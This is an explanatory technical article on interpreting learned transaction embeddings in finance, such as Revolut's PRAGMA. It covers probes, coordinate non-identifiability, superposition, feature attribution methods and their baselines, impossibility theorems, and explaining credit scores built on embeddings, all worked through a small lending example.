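# Explaining learned embeddings through input features and probes, and the limits of doing so in finance

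## What an embedding is and what explaining one means

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a record and passes on to later steps. The record can be a sentence or a photograph, but in finance it is usually a customer's history of card payments, transfers, salary credits and logins. These histories are awkward to model directly because one customer may have forty events and another nine thousand, and a card payment has different fields from a login. An embedding replaces the history with a vector of fixed length, say 192 numbers, which ordinary statistical methods can take as input.

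The part of the model that computes the vector is the encoder, written g. It turns the input x into the embedding z. A further model, the scoring head h, takes the embedding and outputs a score s, such as a probability of default:

z = g(x),  s = h(z)

Developers often train the encoder and the head separately. In *CARTA* (2026), a method for card transactions, the encoder trains alongside a decoder that rebuilds the original fields from z. The developers then discard the decoder, and every later task uses the same 16 numbers unchanged. For *EventGPT*, a banking model trained on public data, Burakov (2026) computed one embedding per customer per month and fitted a separate logistic regression to it for each of ten labels, from product purchases to churn. The head may also take other columns as input. Visa's *Large transaction models (LTMs)* (2026), a marketing brochure, presents embeddings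 as new features for existing risk models. Braithwaite and Udagawa, writing for the digital bank Nubank, describe a network that combines the embedding with the bank's older tabular features and adjusts the encoder at the same time.

Embeddings need explaining because their numbers have no names. A conventional credit model might have a column for overdrafts in the past year, which a lender can at least point to, but nobody defined number 117 of an embedding. People can describe that number in terms of input features, which are the quantities or fields that enter the encoder, such as a transaction's amount or merchant type. They can also use known features, or concepts, which are quantities that people already understand and can compute or label, such as monthly income or whether the customer is a student. Known features may or may not have entered the encoder.

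### How Revolut makes an embedding

PRAGMA is a transaction foundation model, meaning a large encoder trained on payment or banking events without task labels so that its embeddings can serve many tasks. The financial technology company Revolut built it with the chip maker NVIDIA. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues described the design in *PRAGMA* (April 2026).

Each event arrives as a timestamp and a set of fields, which are first broken into tokens, the discrete units that the network processes. The name of a field (the key) becomes one of about 60 tokens, and its value becomes one or more tokens from a set of about 28,000. Numbers go into percentile buckets, common categories such as merchant codes get a token each, and free text splits into word fragments. Time enters as the logarithm of the seconds between the event and the customer's latest one, together with the hour, the day of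 the week and the day of the month. Because a payment of 4.50 enters only as a bucket, no method that traces an embedding back to its inputs can distinguish it from other amounts in the same bucket.

Three transformers then encode the customer's data. Transformers are networks in which each element of a sequence draws on the others through learned weights. One turns the customer's profile (plan, region, balance band) into a vector. Another turns each event into a vector separately. The third combines the profile vector with up to 6,500 event vectors, and its output supplies the embedding.

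Revolut trained its network on 24 billion events from 26 million user records, without labels showing who had defaulted. The training procedure masks (hides) 15% of individual tokens at random, 10% of whole events, and every value of 10% of the keys, and adjusts the weights until the network fills in the gaps well. Other developers, including Nubank and Visa, train their encoders to predict the next transaction instead.

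A team with a task such as credit scoring can then use the encoder in two ways. It can freeze the encoder and fit a linear or logistic regression to the embeddings, which takes a couple of minutes. Or it can fine-tune the encoder lightly with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of extra weights, here 2–4% of the model's parameters. Fine-tuning changes g as well as h, so an explanation of the frozen embedding may not hold for the fine-tuned one.

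In explanation, a probe is a small model trained to predict a known feature from a frozen embedding. Ostroukhov and colleagues call the frozen arrangement an "embedding probe", but it is a scoring head because it predicts the business outcome.

Revolut regards absolute scores as commercially sensitive, so it publishes only relative improvements. It compares the fine-tuned version of its largest model with its existing task-specific models and with the frozen version. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a comparison of the frozen embedding alone with the existing models, shown in the last column below.

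| Task and metric | Fine-tuned vs existing model | Fine-tuned vs frozen | Frozen vs existing model (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, PR-AUC | +130.2% | +10.3% | about +109% |
| Opening a re-engagement message, PR-AUC | +79.4% | +54.1% | about +16% |
| External fraud, precision | +16.7% | +23.8% | about −6% |
| External fraud, recall | +64.7% | +13.3% | about +45% |
| Product recommendation, mean average precision | +40.5% | +68.1% | about −16% |
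| Lifetime value, PR-AUC | +1.8% | +2.9% | about −1% |

(PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well a ranking picks out rare cases.) On these figures, the frozen embedding with a linear head is very strong for credit scoring but worse than the existing model for product recommendation. It does worst on detecting money laundering, where it scored 47.1% below the production system on F0.5, a measure that combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. Ostroukhov and colleagues attribute this partly to the production system's ample training data, but mainly to PRAGMA encoding each customer in isolation, while the production system has features that link customers.

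Relative gains don't show how well a model performs in absolute terms. A rise of 130.2% could take PR-AUC from 0.02 to 0.046 or from 0.30 to 0.69. The later publicity also gives only relative figures. The Paypers' *Revolut launches AI research unit to develop PRAGMA model* relays company claims of 2.3 times higher accuracy on default risk, 65% more fraud cases detected, 17% better alert precision and 41% more relevant recommendations. These look like rounded figures from the first column of the table, with PR-AUC renamed "accuracy". Visa's researchers also report relative gains. In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) put the benefit of their embeddings to a recommendation model at 104% in the abstract and 90% in the introduction.

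Absolute numbers are available only for public data, on which Burakov found that frozen embeddings predicted product purchases with a mean ROC-AUC of 0.787, against 0.808 for 114 hand-built features. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen buyer ranks above a randomly chosen non-buyer. His model is far smaller than PRAGMA, so the result does not refute Revolut's. He also points out that Revolut, Nubank, Visa and Starling Bank have neither released their trained models nor tested them on public data, so outsiders cannot check explanations of those embeddings either.

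### A lending example with two inputs

A model small enough to work through by hand makes the ideas easier to pin down. Suppose a lender's encoder has two inputs, x1 for overdrafts and x2 for salary regularity. Both are standardised, so that 0 is the average customer and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and they are independent of each other. The encoder computes

z1 = 0.8x1 − 0.6x2
z2 = 0.6x1 + 0.8x2

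and the scoring head computes a risk score, where higher means riskier:

s = 2z1 + z2 = 2.2x1 − 0.4x2

One applicant has x = (1.5, −0.5), which means she has many more overdrafts than average and a somewhat irregular salary. Her embedding is z = (1.5, 0.5) and her score is 3.5.

The toy example leaves out most of what makes real cases hard. Its encoder is linear and loses no information, and it receives "overdrafts" as a ready-made input, whereas in PRAGMA an overdraft count would be a known feature that somebody has to compute from thousands of tokens. But readers can check every claim about the toy example by hand.

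### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A request to "explain the embedding" can mean any of these:

- Which inputs produced this vector?
- What information does the vector hold?
- What does the score use?

Finding which inputs produced the vector means analyzing the encoder. The usual method is feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its input features, relative to a reference input called the baseline. Shapley values are the best-known version. For the applicant above, with the average customer as the baseline, z1 = 1.5 splits into 1.2 from overdrafts and 0.3 from salary regularity. This split is easy to compute because the encoder is linear.

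An embedding holds the information that someone could recover from it, and a feature is called decodable if a probe can predict it from the embedding. Here both inputs are decodable because they can be recovered exactly, as x1 = 0.8z1 + 0.6z2 and x2 = −0.6z1 + 0.8z2. A decodable feature need not have been an input. If students tend to have irregular salaries, a probe can predict student status from z better than chance, although the encoder has no field for it. Other information may be missing from the embedding. In the money-laundering case, if links between customers never enter the encoder, a more complex head cannot simply read them off one customer's embedding.

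The score may use much less information than the embedding contains. In the example, it responds strongly to overdrafts (2.2) and weakly to salary regularity (−0.4). Now suppose the lender keeps the encoder but replaces the head with s = 0.8z1 + 0.6z2, which equals x1. The embedding has not changed, and a probe for salary regularity is still perfect, but the new score ignores salary regularity completely. If the lender relied on the probe to tell an applicant that her irregular salary counted against her, it would be giving her a false reason, and US lenders must give applicants true and specific reasons for a refusal.

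The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a six-step scale. The lowest claim is that some decoder can predict the feature from the representation better than a guess made without it. A claim near the top is that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the supposed pathway, and the highest is that an account of the mechanism predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom. Supporting a higher claim requires a different kind of experiment, however accurate the probe is.

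### Why a single coordinate has no meaning of its own

Interpreting an embedding's numbers one at a time can mislead. In the example, z1 has a correlation of 0.8 with overdrafts, but that alone does not justify calling it the overdraft coordinate.

But the model could have had different coordinates and behaved identically. Suppose we replace the embedding z by Az, where A is any invertible matrix (a linear transformation that can be undone), and replace the head h(z) by h(A⁻¹z). The new head undoes the transformation before scoring, so every applicant's score stays the same, because A⁻¹Az = z.

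For example, one choice of A replaces z1 with 2z1 + z2 and leaves z2 unchanged. The applicant's embedding becomes (3.5, 0.5), and the new head outputs the first coordinate. Every applicant has the same z2 as before, but its weight in the score has gone from 1 to 0. So we can't say how much the second coordinate matters until we choose the first, and the model's behaviour doesn't determine that choice. A different A makes the coordinates equal to x1 and x2, which raises the correlation between the first coordinate and overdrafts from 0.8 to 1 without changing the information in the embedding.

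Changes of coordinates also occur in ordinary practice. Ostroukhov and colleagues rescale each coordinate of PRAGMA's embeddings to a common spread before they fit a linear head. Even this mild change can reorder a ranking of coordinates by weight.

A direction, meaning a weighted combination of coordinates taken to stand for a known feature, does survive a change of coordinates if its weights change too. Salary regularity is −0.6z1 + 0.8z2 in the original coordinates. After the first transformation above, it is −0.3 times the new first coordinate plus 1.1 times the second, and both formulas give −0.5 for the applicant. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, state the general rule that the probe changes with the coordinates and its output for each input stays the same. They also warn that if the rules for building a probe favour particular coordinates, a feature can look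 accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another, though the represented information is the same. A probe limited to a single coordinate is an extreme case. Distances are also unreliable, because any A that does more than rotate, reflect or uniformly scale the space can change which customers count as similar.

Lee and Kondor also prove a converse. If two models with linear heads give identical scores on every input, then one model's embedding is an invertible matrix times the other's, provided the embeddings span the whole space and the heads have full rank. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) had already derived a similar result for a class of learned representations. The rank condition requires at least as many output scores as the embedding has numbers. A language model can easily meet it because it scores every word fragment in its vocabulary.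 A lender's model with one default score and a 192-number embedding cannot, so its scores constrain the embedding far less. In the example, an encoder that output only (s, 0) would leave every score unchanged, but nobody could recover salary regularity from its embedding.

Rotating the coordinates is enough to separate the toy model's two features because they lie along perpendicular directions. Real embeddings may hold more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one picks up traces of others. Shi and colleagues give a minimal example that stores two independent yes/no features in one number, z = f1 − f2. If both features are rare, the sign of z nearly always gives the right answer, failing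 only when both occur together and cancel out. A linear probe explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare they are, so a feature may be present even when a linear probe for it performs poorly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks but called it "very unclear" how far its findings generalise to real ones. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) argues that an embedding made by averaging a customer's interactions is, in expectation, a sum of a few behavioural directions, and that these directions overlap for related habits, such as those of a "coffee connoisseur" and a "home barista".

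## Tracing an embedding back to its input features

To attribute an embedding to its inputs, an analyst chooses a single number to explain, a method, a baseline, and a way to group the raw tokens into readable fields or events. Each choice can change the result, sometimes including its sign. The analyst then tests the result by deleting or swapping inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so a ranking of features means little unless its author reports the choices behind it.

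### Choosing the number to explain

An attribution divides one number among the inputs, but an embedding is a list of numbers. The most literal solution is to attribute each coordinate separately. For the applicant in the lending example, with the average customer as the baseline, this gives:

| Coordinate | From overdrafts (x1) | From salary regularity (x2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
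| z2 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

Each entry is a coefficient times an input, so the 0.3 is −0.6 times −0.5. A 192-number embedding would need 192 such rows. One way to reduce the number of rows is to compress the embedding first. *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* (Feito-Casares, Melgarejo-Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to place its embeddings of network traffic on a low-dimensional map, then uses Shapley values to find which traffic features shape the map.

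Another remedy is to collapse the rows into one figure per input. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) compares three ways of doing this for image networks. A plain mean keeps the signs, so effects can cancel. Salary regularity sums to −0.1 in the table above, although it moves both coordinates. Taking absolute values prevents this, giving 2.1 for overdrafts and 0.7 for salary regularity, which is 25% of the embedding's total attribution. Bertolini and colleagues also propose the variance of a feature's attributions across coordinates, because it highlights fewer parts of an image. The variance is 0.045 for overdrafts and 0.245 for salary regularity, which reverses the ranking. Overdrafts raise both coordinates by similar amounts, so they have little variance however large their effect is. For finding inputs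 that the embedding ignores, Bertolini and colleagues recommend absolute values, which sum to zero only if every entry is zero.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, avoid choosing a coordinate by explaining an inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. They hold the record's own embedding g(x) fixed, and let a perturbed input x̃ vary:

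q(x̃) = g(x) · g(x̃)

An attribution method then divides q(x), the value at the actual record, among the inputs. The result is called label-free feature importance because no labels are needed to determine which output matters. Each coordinate counts in proportion to its value for this record. If the attribution method is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the output minus the baseline's output, the importances add up to the squared length of the embedding minus a constant. For the applicant, q(x̃) = 1.5z̃1 + 0.5z̃2, which simplifies to 1.5x̃1 − 0.5x̃2. Overdrafts get 2.25 and salary regularity gets 0.25. The total is 2.5, which equals the embedding's squared length, 1.5² + 0.5².

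So the share of salary regularity depends heavily on the summary, and also on the coordinate system. The table below repeats the calculation after replacing z1 with 2z1 + z2, a change that a new scoring head can undo completely.

| Summary | Share of salary regularity, original coordinates | Share after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 25% | 12.5% |
| Variance | 84% | 6% |
| Label-free importance | 10% | 4% |

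Label-free importance has the advantage of staying the same when the space is rotated, because rotation preserves every inner product. The other two summaries change under rotation, and stretching the space affects all three. A figure like "salary regularity accounts for 25% of the embedding" therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

Attributing a fixed direction avoids this problem, provided the direction's weights change along with the coordinates. Any direction works, including one a probe has learned. A direction also gives the number being attributed a meaning, which q(x̃) lacks. Label-free importance identifies the inputs that keep a customer's embedding where it is, but a lender will usually want to know something more specific.

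Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, explain a record's embedding by comparing it with two sets of records chosen by the user, a corpus and a foil. The number to explain is the record's average similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foil. Similarity is the cosine, the inner product after scaling both embeddings to length 1. A lender could use past defaulters as the corpus and a random sample of customers as the foil, and ask which events make an applicant resemble the defaulters more than customers in general. Lin and colleagues prove that this number is the inner product of the record's scaled embedding with a single direction, which points from the average foil record towards the average corpus record. They found that a corpus of one record can work well, and that adding records beyond 20 hardly changed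 the results. The method cannot explain resemblance to a corpus that the encoder has learned nothing about, so it makes sense to check first that the embedding distinguishes the corpus from other records.

The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a method for explaining why two particular records have similar embeddings. It assigns the similarity to pairs of inputs, one from each record. Suppose a second customer has x = (1, 1) and so z = (0.2, 1.4). The inner product of her embedding with the applicant's is 1.0, of which the two overdraft counts contribute 1.5 and the two salary measures −0.5. In a real encoder, a salary credit in one history paired with a rent payment in the other could also contribute. To make the attributions exact, *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) subtracts the embedding of a reference input, made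 of padding tokens, from every embedding, and replaces the cosine with the inner product because a zero vector has no direction. These changes require fine-tuning, but approximate attributions are available without altering the model.

### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

F(x) denotes the chosen number. To attribute every coordinate, an analyst applies each formula below with F = z1, then with F = z2, and so on.

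The gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which F changes when input i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It needs no baseline. The gradient of z1 is 0.8 with respect to overdrafts and −0.6 with respect to salary regularity, for every applicant. Gradients can badly understate an input whose effect has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example F(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, F rises by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034.

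Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline b to the record x, and multiplying by the distance that each input travels:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. In Sarpong and Commey's example, the exact integral gives the full 0.993. In practice, software approximates the integral with an average over perhaps 20 points.

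Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a cost among players. Let v(S) be the value of F when only the inputs in the set S are present. Then the attribution of input i, out of n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that excludes i. This is easier to understand as a procedure. Start with every input absent, add the inputs one at a time in a random order, and note how much F changes when i arrives. The average of that change over all orders is φᵢ. Shapley values are also complete, and they don't need gradients, so they work for tree models as well as neural networks.

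The formula does not specify what it means for an input to be absent. A simple answer is to set the input to its baseline value, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley. Different choices of v give very different attributions, and the theorem that only Shapley values satisfy certain desirable axioms applies only after v has been chosen. The theorem therefore cannot show that one set of attributions is the right one, though Sundararajan and Najmi point out that people often cite it to defend Shapley values.

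Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley give identical attributions for linear encoders but can differ when inputs interact. If F = x1·x2² and the baseline is zero, Baseline Shapley assigns half of F to each input, while integrated gradients assign a third to x1 and two thirds to x2 because x2 is squared.

The attribution method can also add patterns of its own. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares six attribution methods on two text classifiers. In a test on artificial sequences containing only full stops and commas, the plain gradient put far too much weight on the start of the text. Transaction encoders may not have the same bias, but an analyst can easily check by feeding the encoder histories made of uninformative events and seeing whether the attributions favour the oldest or newest events.

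### Choosing the baseline

An attribution is measured relative to a baseline, so it depends on which baseline is chosen. With a linear encoder, changing the baseline changes the sizes of the attributions in a simple way, but when inputs interact, the effect can be much less intuitive. Suppose the lender's encoder has an extra coordinate, x1·x2, which equals 1.5 × −0.5 = −0.75 for the applicant.

If the baseline is the average customer, (0, 0), the product stays at zero until both inputs are set to their actual values. Whichever input is set last gets the whole −0.75, and averaging over the two orders gives each input −0.375.

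Now compare the applicant with somebody who has an average number of overdrafts but a very regular salary, (0, 1). If overdrafts arrive first, the product goes from 0 to 1.5, and adding salary regularity then takes it down to −0.75, a change of −2.25. If salary regularity arrives first, the product stays at 0, and adding overdrafts then takes it to −0.75. So overdrafts get the average of 1.5 and −0.75, which is +0.375, and salary regularity gets the average of −2.25 and 0, which is −1.125. The applicant, the encoder and the method are all the same as before, but the sign for overdrafts has flipped. (Integrated gradients give the same figures in both cases.)

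Neither answer is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if the analyst doesn't state the baseline or presents one choice as canonical. The analyst still has to choose one, and some baselines fit the question better than others. The average customer is easy to define for standardised columns, but there is no average of two transaction histories. An analyst can instead use many real customers as baselines and average the attributions, though this takes more computation. The average can hide that an attribution's sign depends on the comparison customer, so the spread is worth checking too.

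For an encoder like PRAGMA, which Revolut trained by hiding parts of each record, the token that marks a hidden value is a natural baseline. The encoder was trained on records with a few events hidden, so replacing one event with this token should produce an input similar to its training data. The training data is less likely to have included a record with everything hidden, which is the starting point for both integrated gradients and Shapley values.

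### Grouping tokens into fields and events

One card payment may take up a dozen tokens, and an attribution to a fragment of a merchant's name is of little use. The analyst therefore has to group attributions by event ("the overdraft on 3 March"), by field ("all merchant types") or by some combination, such as all gambling payments in the last quarter. Grouping by event suits questions about an individual customer. To find out what kinds of data the encoder relies on, it is better to group by field, which also matches one of the ways Revolut hid data in training.

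With integrated gradients, the analyst can compute attributions for single tokens. Because tokens are discrete, the straight-line path has to run between the vectors that the network uses to represent them, and most points on the path don't correspond to any actual token. The analyst sums the attributions to the numbers in each vector to get the token's attribution, then sums the token attributions to get the event's.

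The Shapley value of a group of inputs can depend on whether the inputs are grouped before the calculation or their separate values are added afterwards. For example, if F = x1·x2·x3 and the baseline is zero, each input treated separately gets a third of the output, so x2 and x3 get two thirds between them. They get only half if they are treated as one group. An analyst who wants Shapley values for events should therefore define the events before the calculation.

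Grouping also makes Shapley values practical to compute. An exact calculation evaluates every subset of the inputs. There are 1,024 subsets for 10 groups, about 10¹⁸ for PRAGMA's 60 or so field names, and far more for thousands of events. Beyond a couple of dozen groups, analysts usually sample random orders and accept some error. They should then rerun the calculation with different samples, because a ranking that changes between runs is not reliable evidence about the encoder.

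### Correlated inputs and unrealistic records

Unlike the toy lender's two independent inputs, a real customer's salary, rent, balance and spending are correlated. Replacing some of them with baseline values produces records that no customer could have, such as a history with no salary credits but the same rent, savings transfers and high balance. The encoder's training data contained no records like that, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, and the attribution averages over those outputs.

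PRAGMA measures time back from the customer's latest event, so deleting that event and reprocessing the record also changes the time of every other event. The resulting shift in the embedding then reflects both the missing event and the changed times. Hiding the event's fields while keeping its timestamp avoids this.

The usual treatment of absent inputs, called marginal or interventional, replaces them with values from randomly drawn customers, whether or not those values fit the inputs that remain:

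v(S) = average of F(x_S, b_rest) over customers b

The conditional treatment allows only combinations that occur together. It averages F over customers who match the applicant on the inputs in S:

v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal and conditional versions agree if the inputs are independent. If they aren't, the conditional version avoids unrealistic records, but it can attribute part of the output to inputs that the encoder ignores. Suppose that overdrafts (x1) and salary regularity had a joint normal distribution with a correlation of −0.5, and that the number to explain were x1 itself, which is 1.5 for this applicant. Given only her salary regularity of −0.5, the expected value of x1 is 0.25. Salary regularity therefore adds 0.25 if it is added before overdrafts and nothing if it is added after, so its attribution is the average, 0.125. The marginal version gives it zero.

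Sundararajan and Najmi found this in practice with a linear model of diabetes progression that used only 3 of its 10 features. The conditional version gave nonzero attributions to the other 7. They warn that a fairness audit could conclude that a model uses a feature it ignores. They also show that when no other record matches the applicant exactly on any feature, the first feature added gets the whole difference from the average. Averaging over the orders then gives all features equal attributions, whatever the model does. Transaction histories are close to this extreme, because almost any combination of amounts and times is unique.

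Smoothing, which counts near matches as matches, reduces the problem but requires an arbitrary choice of how near. Other remedies fit a statistical distribution to the inputs or train a generative model to fill in plausible values. Sarpong and Commey note that this second model needs its own validation. For tabular models such as credit scoring, they recommend reporting marginal attributions by default and discussing conditional ones when the correlation is structural, for instance when one column is computed from another. That seems right for embeddings too, if the question is what the encoder does with its inputs. Conditional attributions are better for asking what an input reveals about the embedding, including through other inputs.

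Unrealistic records also make deception possible. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial records that common attribution software generates. The software's explanations then don't reveal the discrimination, and an outside auditor who receives only attributions could not easily detect it.

### Testing an attribution by deleting and swapping inputs

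If an attribution correctly identifies the inputs that matter most, removing them should move the embedding further than removing others. One can test this by ranking the groups by attribution, removing the top few, rerunning the encoder, and measuring the distance between the old and new embeddings, then repeating the process with the same number of randomly chosen groups. In the lending example, setting overdrafts to the average moves the embedding by 1.5, and setting salary regularity to the average moves it by 0.5. This agrees with the ranking by absolute values and contradicts the ranking by variance.

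Crabbé and van der Schaar ran this test on three encoders trained on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. Removing the inputs with the highest label-free importance shifted the embedding much further than removing random ones, and the shift grew fastest over the first few inputs. Integrated gradients did best on all three. The heartbeat recordings are the most similar to a customer's history, although they are regular series of a single quantity.

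An attribution can pass this test and still leave a more specific question unanswered. Lin and colleagues used a network for bone X-rays and took 100 X-rays of one class, normal or abnormal, as the corpus. Starting from a blurred X-ray, they restored its pixels in order of attribution and recorded the probability that a classifier assigned to the corpus class. For label-free importance, they used the cosine in place of the inner product. The figures below are averages of the recorded probability over this process for attributions by integrated gradients, and higher values are better.

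| Number explained | X-ray from the corpus class | X-ray from the other class |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to own embedding (label-free) | 0.631 | 0.394 |
| Similarity to corpus minus foil | 0.807 | 0.647 |
| None (random order) | 0.624 | 0.406 |

Label-free importance did no better than a random order on the X-rays, even those from the corpus class. It did beat a random order on photographs from the corpus class, scoring 0.362 against 0.269 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The corpus method scored 0.422 on ImageNet and came first in nearly all comparisons. One exception was integrated gradients on a set of small photographs, where the corpus method scored 0.386 and label-free importance scored 0.403. The results support choosing the number to explain according to the question being asked, though all of them come from images.

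Deletion tests, like the attributions they test, create unrealistic records. An embedding may move a long way simply because the encoder has never seen anything like the altered input. Replacing events with the corresponding ones from a similar real customer distorts the record less than deleting them, and repeating the test with several kinds of replacement shows whether the ranking depends on the kind used.

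Another check is to rerun the attribution on an untrained copy of the encoder with random weights. If the result looks the same, it reflects the input or the architecture more than anything the encoder learned. Bertolini and colleagues found that multiplying gradients by activations (the values inside the network) failed this check in the early layers of an image network, while plain gradients passed.

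Attributions also apply only to the encoder they were computed for. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared four encoders of the same handwritten digits, each trained on a different task, such as removing noise or filling in missing parts. The correlations between their attributions were only 0.31 to 0.44. A lender who fine-tunes an encoder should therefore compute its attributions again.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

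Even an attribution that passes these tests may not show how the number would change if an input changed, which is what people most want to learn from it. If overdrafts have a positive attribution, fewer overdrafts would not necessarily lower the number. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of inference can fail for a wide class of methods.

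A one-input example shows why. Suppose one number in an embedding depends only on x1, the overdraft input, which is 0 at the baseline and 1.5 for the applicant. In encoder A the number is 0.8x1. In encoder B it is 2x1 up to x1 = 1, then falls by 1.6 for each further unit. Both encoders give 0 at the baseline and 1.2 for the applicant, so by completeness both attributions are 1.2. But a small decrease in the applicant's x1 would lower the number in encoder A and raise it in encoder B. The attribution correctly accounts for the difference from the baseline, but it can't show which encoder the lender has.

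The general theorem covers any feature, any attribution method that is complete and linear, and any model class that is rich enough. A method is linear if, when F is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values are both complete and linear. Conditional Shapley values can violate linearity when inputs are correlated, as the attribution of 0.125 to an unused input showed, but this is hardly an advantage. The proof also assumes that inputs vary continuously around the record and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. To be rich enough, the model class must contain functions that behave in any specified way near the record and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

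Under these assumptions, for every possible attribution value and every possible local behaviour, some model in the class has both. Now suppose that somebody uses only the attribution to decide between two local behaviours, such as "F rises with overdrafts" and "F falls with overdrafts". Bilodeau and colleagues measure the test by its worst case over all models in the class. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. They prove that

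specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, which ignores the model entirely, already achieves equality.

This is a worst-case result, and it would matter less if training rarely produced models like encoder B. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested how well attributions could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. These networks were classifiers and regression models, so the experiments don't show how often attributions mislead for embeddings. The theorem applies to any number computed from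 an embedding, provided the encoder is flexible enough and its inputs are continuous. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few values, which would include amounts sorted into percentile buckets.

Despite the theorems, attributions remain valid as a division of the difference between a record and a baseline. If the encoder is linear, as in the lending example, they also show how it behaves everywhere. For very small changes to the input, the gradient is reliable by definition. For larger changes, the analyst can change the input and run the encoder again, as a deletion or swap test does.

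Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs a guarantee would take. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the analyst wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. For one feature, their formula gives 92% sensitivity after five runs at randomly chosen values, with no false alarms. For ten features that may change together, the number of runs rises to about 20,000, and it keeps growing exponentially with the number of features, which makes it impossible to search a history of several thousand events this way. But a lender with a specific question, such as whether removing three overdrafts would move the applicant's embedding away from those of past defaulters, can answer it directly with a few runs of the encoder.

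## Explaining a score that is computed from an embedding

Lenders that adopt embeddings usually add the embedding's coordinates to the columns they already have and fit one scoring head to everything. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nubank did this with 291 ordinary columns to predict credit default. Some of these columns, such as average spending, summarise the kind of transactions the encoder reads, while others, such as credit bureau scores, come from elsewhere.

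The head is often a linear model or boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. TreeSHAP, the usual tool for explaining boosted trees, computes Shapley values for the head's input columns. It treats an embedding coordinate like any other column, so it may rank "embedding 37" between income and overdrafts, which gives neither the lender nor the applicant useful information.

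The ranking can also make the whole embedding look less important than it is, because its influence may be spread over many coordinates. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, trained boosted trees on synthetic payments with 79 columns, 64 of which were coordinates of embeddings for the sending and receiving accounts. No coordinate ranked above twelfth. The largest had a mean absolute Shapley value of 0.013, against 0.40 for the number of distinct senders to the receiving account. But 64 coordinates of that size would total 0.83, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the embedding mattered less than the sender count. Training the model without the embeddings and the other graph features gives better evidence, and it raised average precision (a measure close to PR-AUC) from 0.761 to 0.768.

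Systems that pass on only the top few features would be especially vulnerable to this. At the Singapore bank OCBC, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, detect accounts that launder the proceeds of fraud using 280 engineered features and no embeddings. A language model turns the ten features with the largest Shapley values into a short explanation for analysts and is instructed to cite only those features. This works because every feature has a name. If the bank added an embedding, its coordinates could each miss the top ten even if together they dominated the score, and any that made the list would have no meaning for the language model to describe.

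There are four main ways to explain a score computed from an embedding: treat the embedding as one feature, trace its coordinates back to the encoder's inputs, explain the encoder and head together as a single function, or fit a simpler model to the scores.

### Treating the embedding as one feature

In the lending example, s = 2z1 + z2, and the applicant's embedding is (1.5, 0.5). With the average customer as the baseline, a standard report attributes 3.0 to z1 and 0.5 to z2. After the earlier change of coordinates, which replaces z1 with 2z1 + z2, it attributes 3.5 to the new first coordinate and 0 to the second. The total for the embedding is 3.5 in both cases.

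If the head is linear, the analyst can add up the attributions of the embedding's coordinates. Boosted trees are harder because they let columns interact. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) apply the Shapley formula to groups of features instead of single features, so the whole embedding is either present or absent. They prove that a group's value equals the sum of its features' separate values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. A head that combines an embedding with columns computed from the same transactions will usually violate both conditions.

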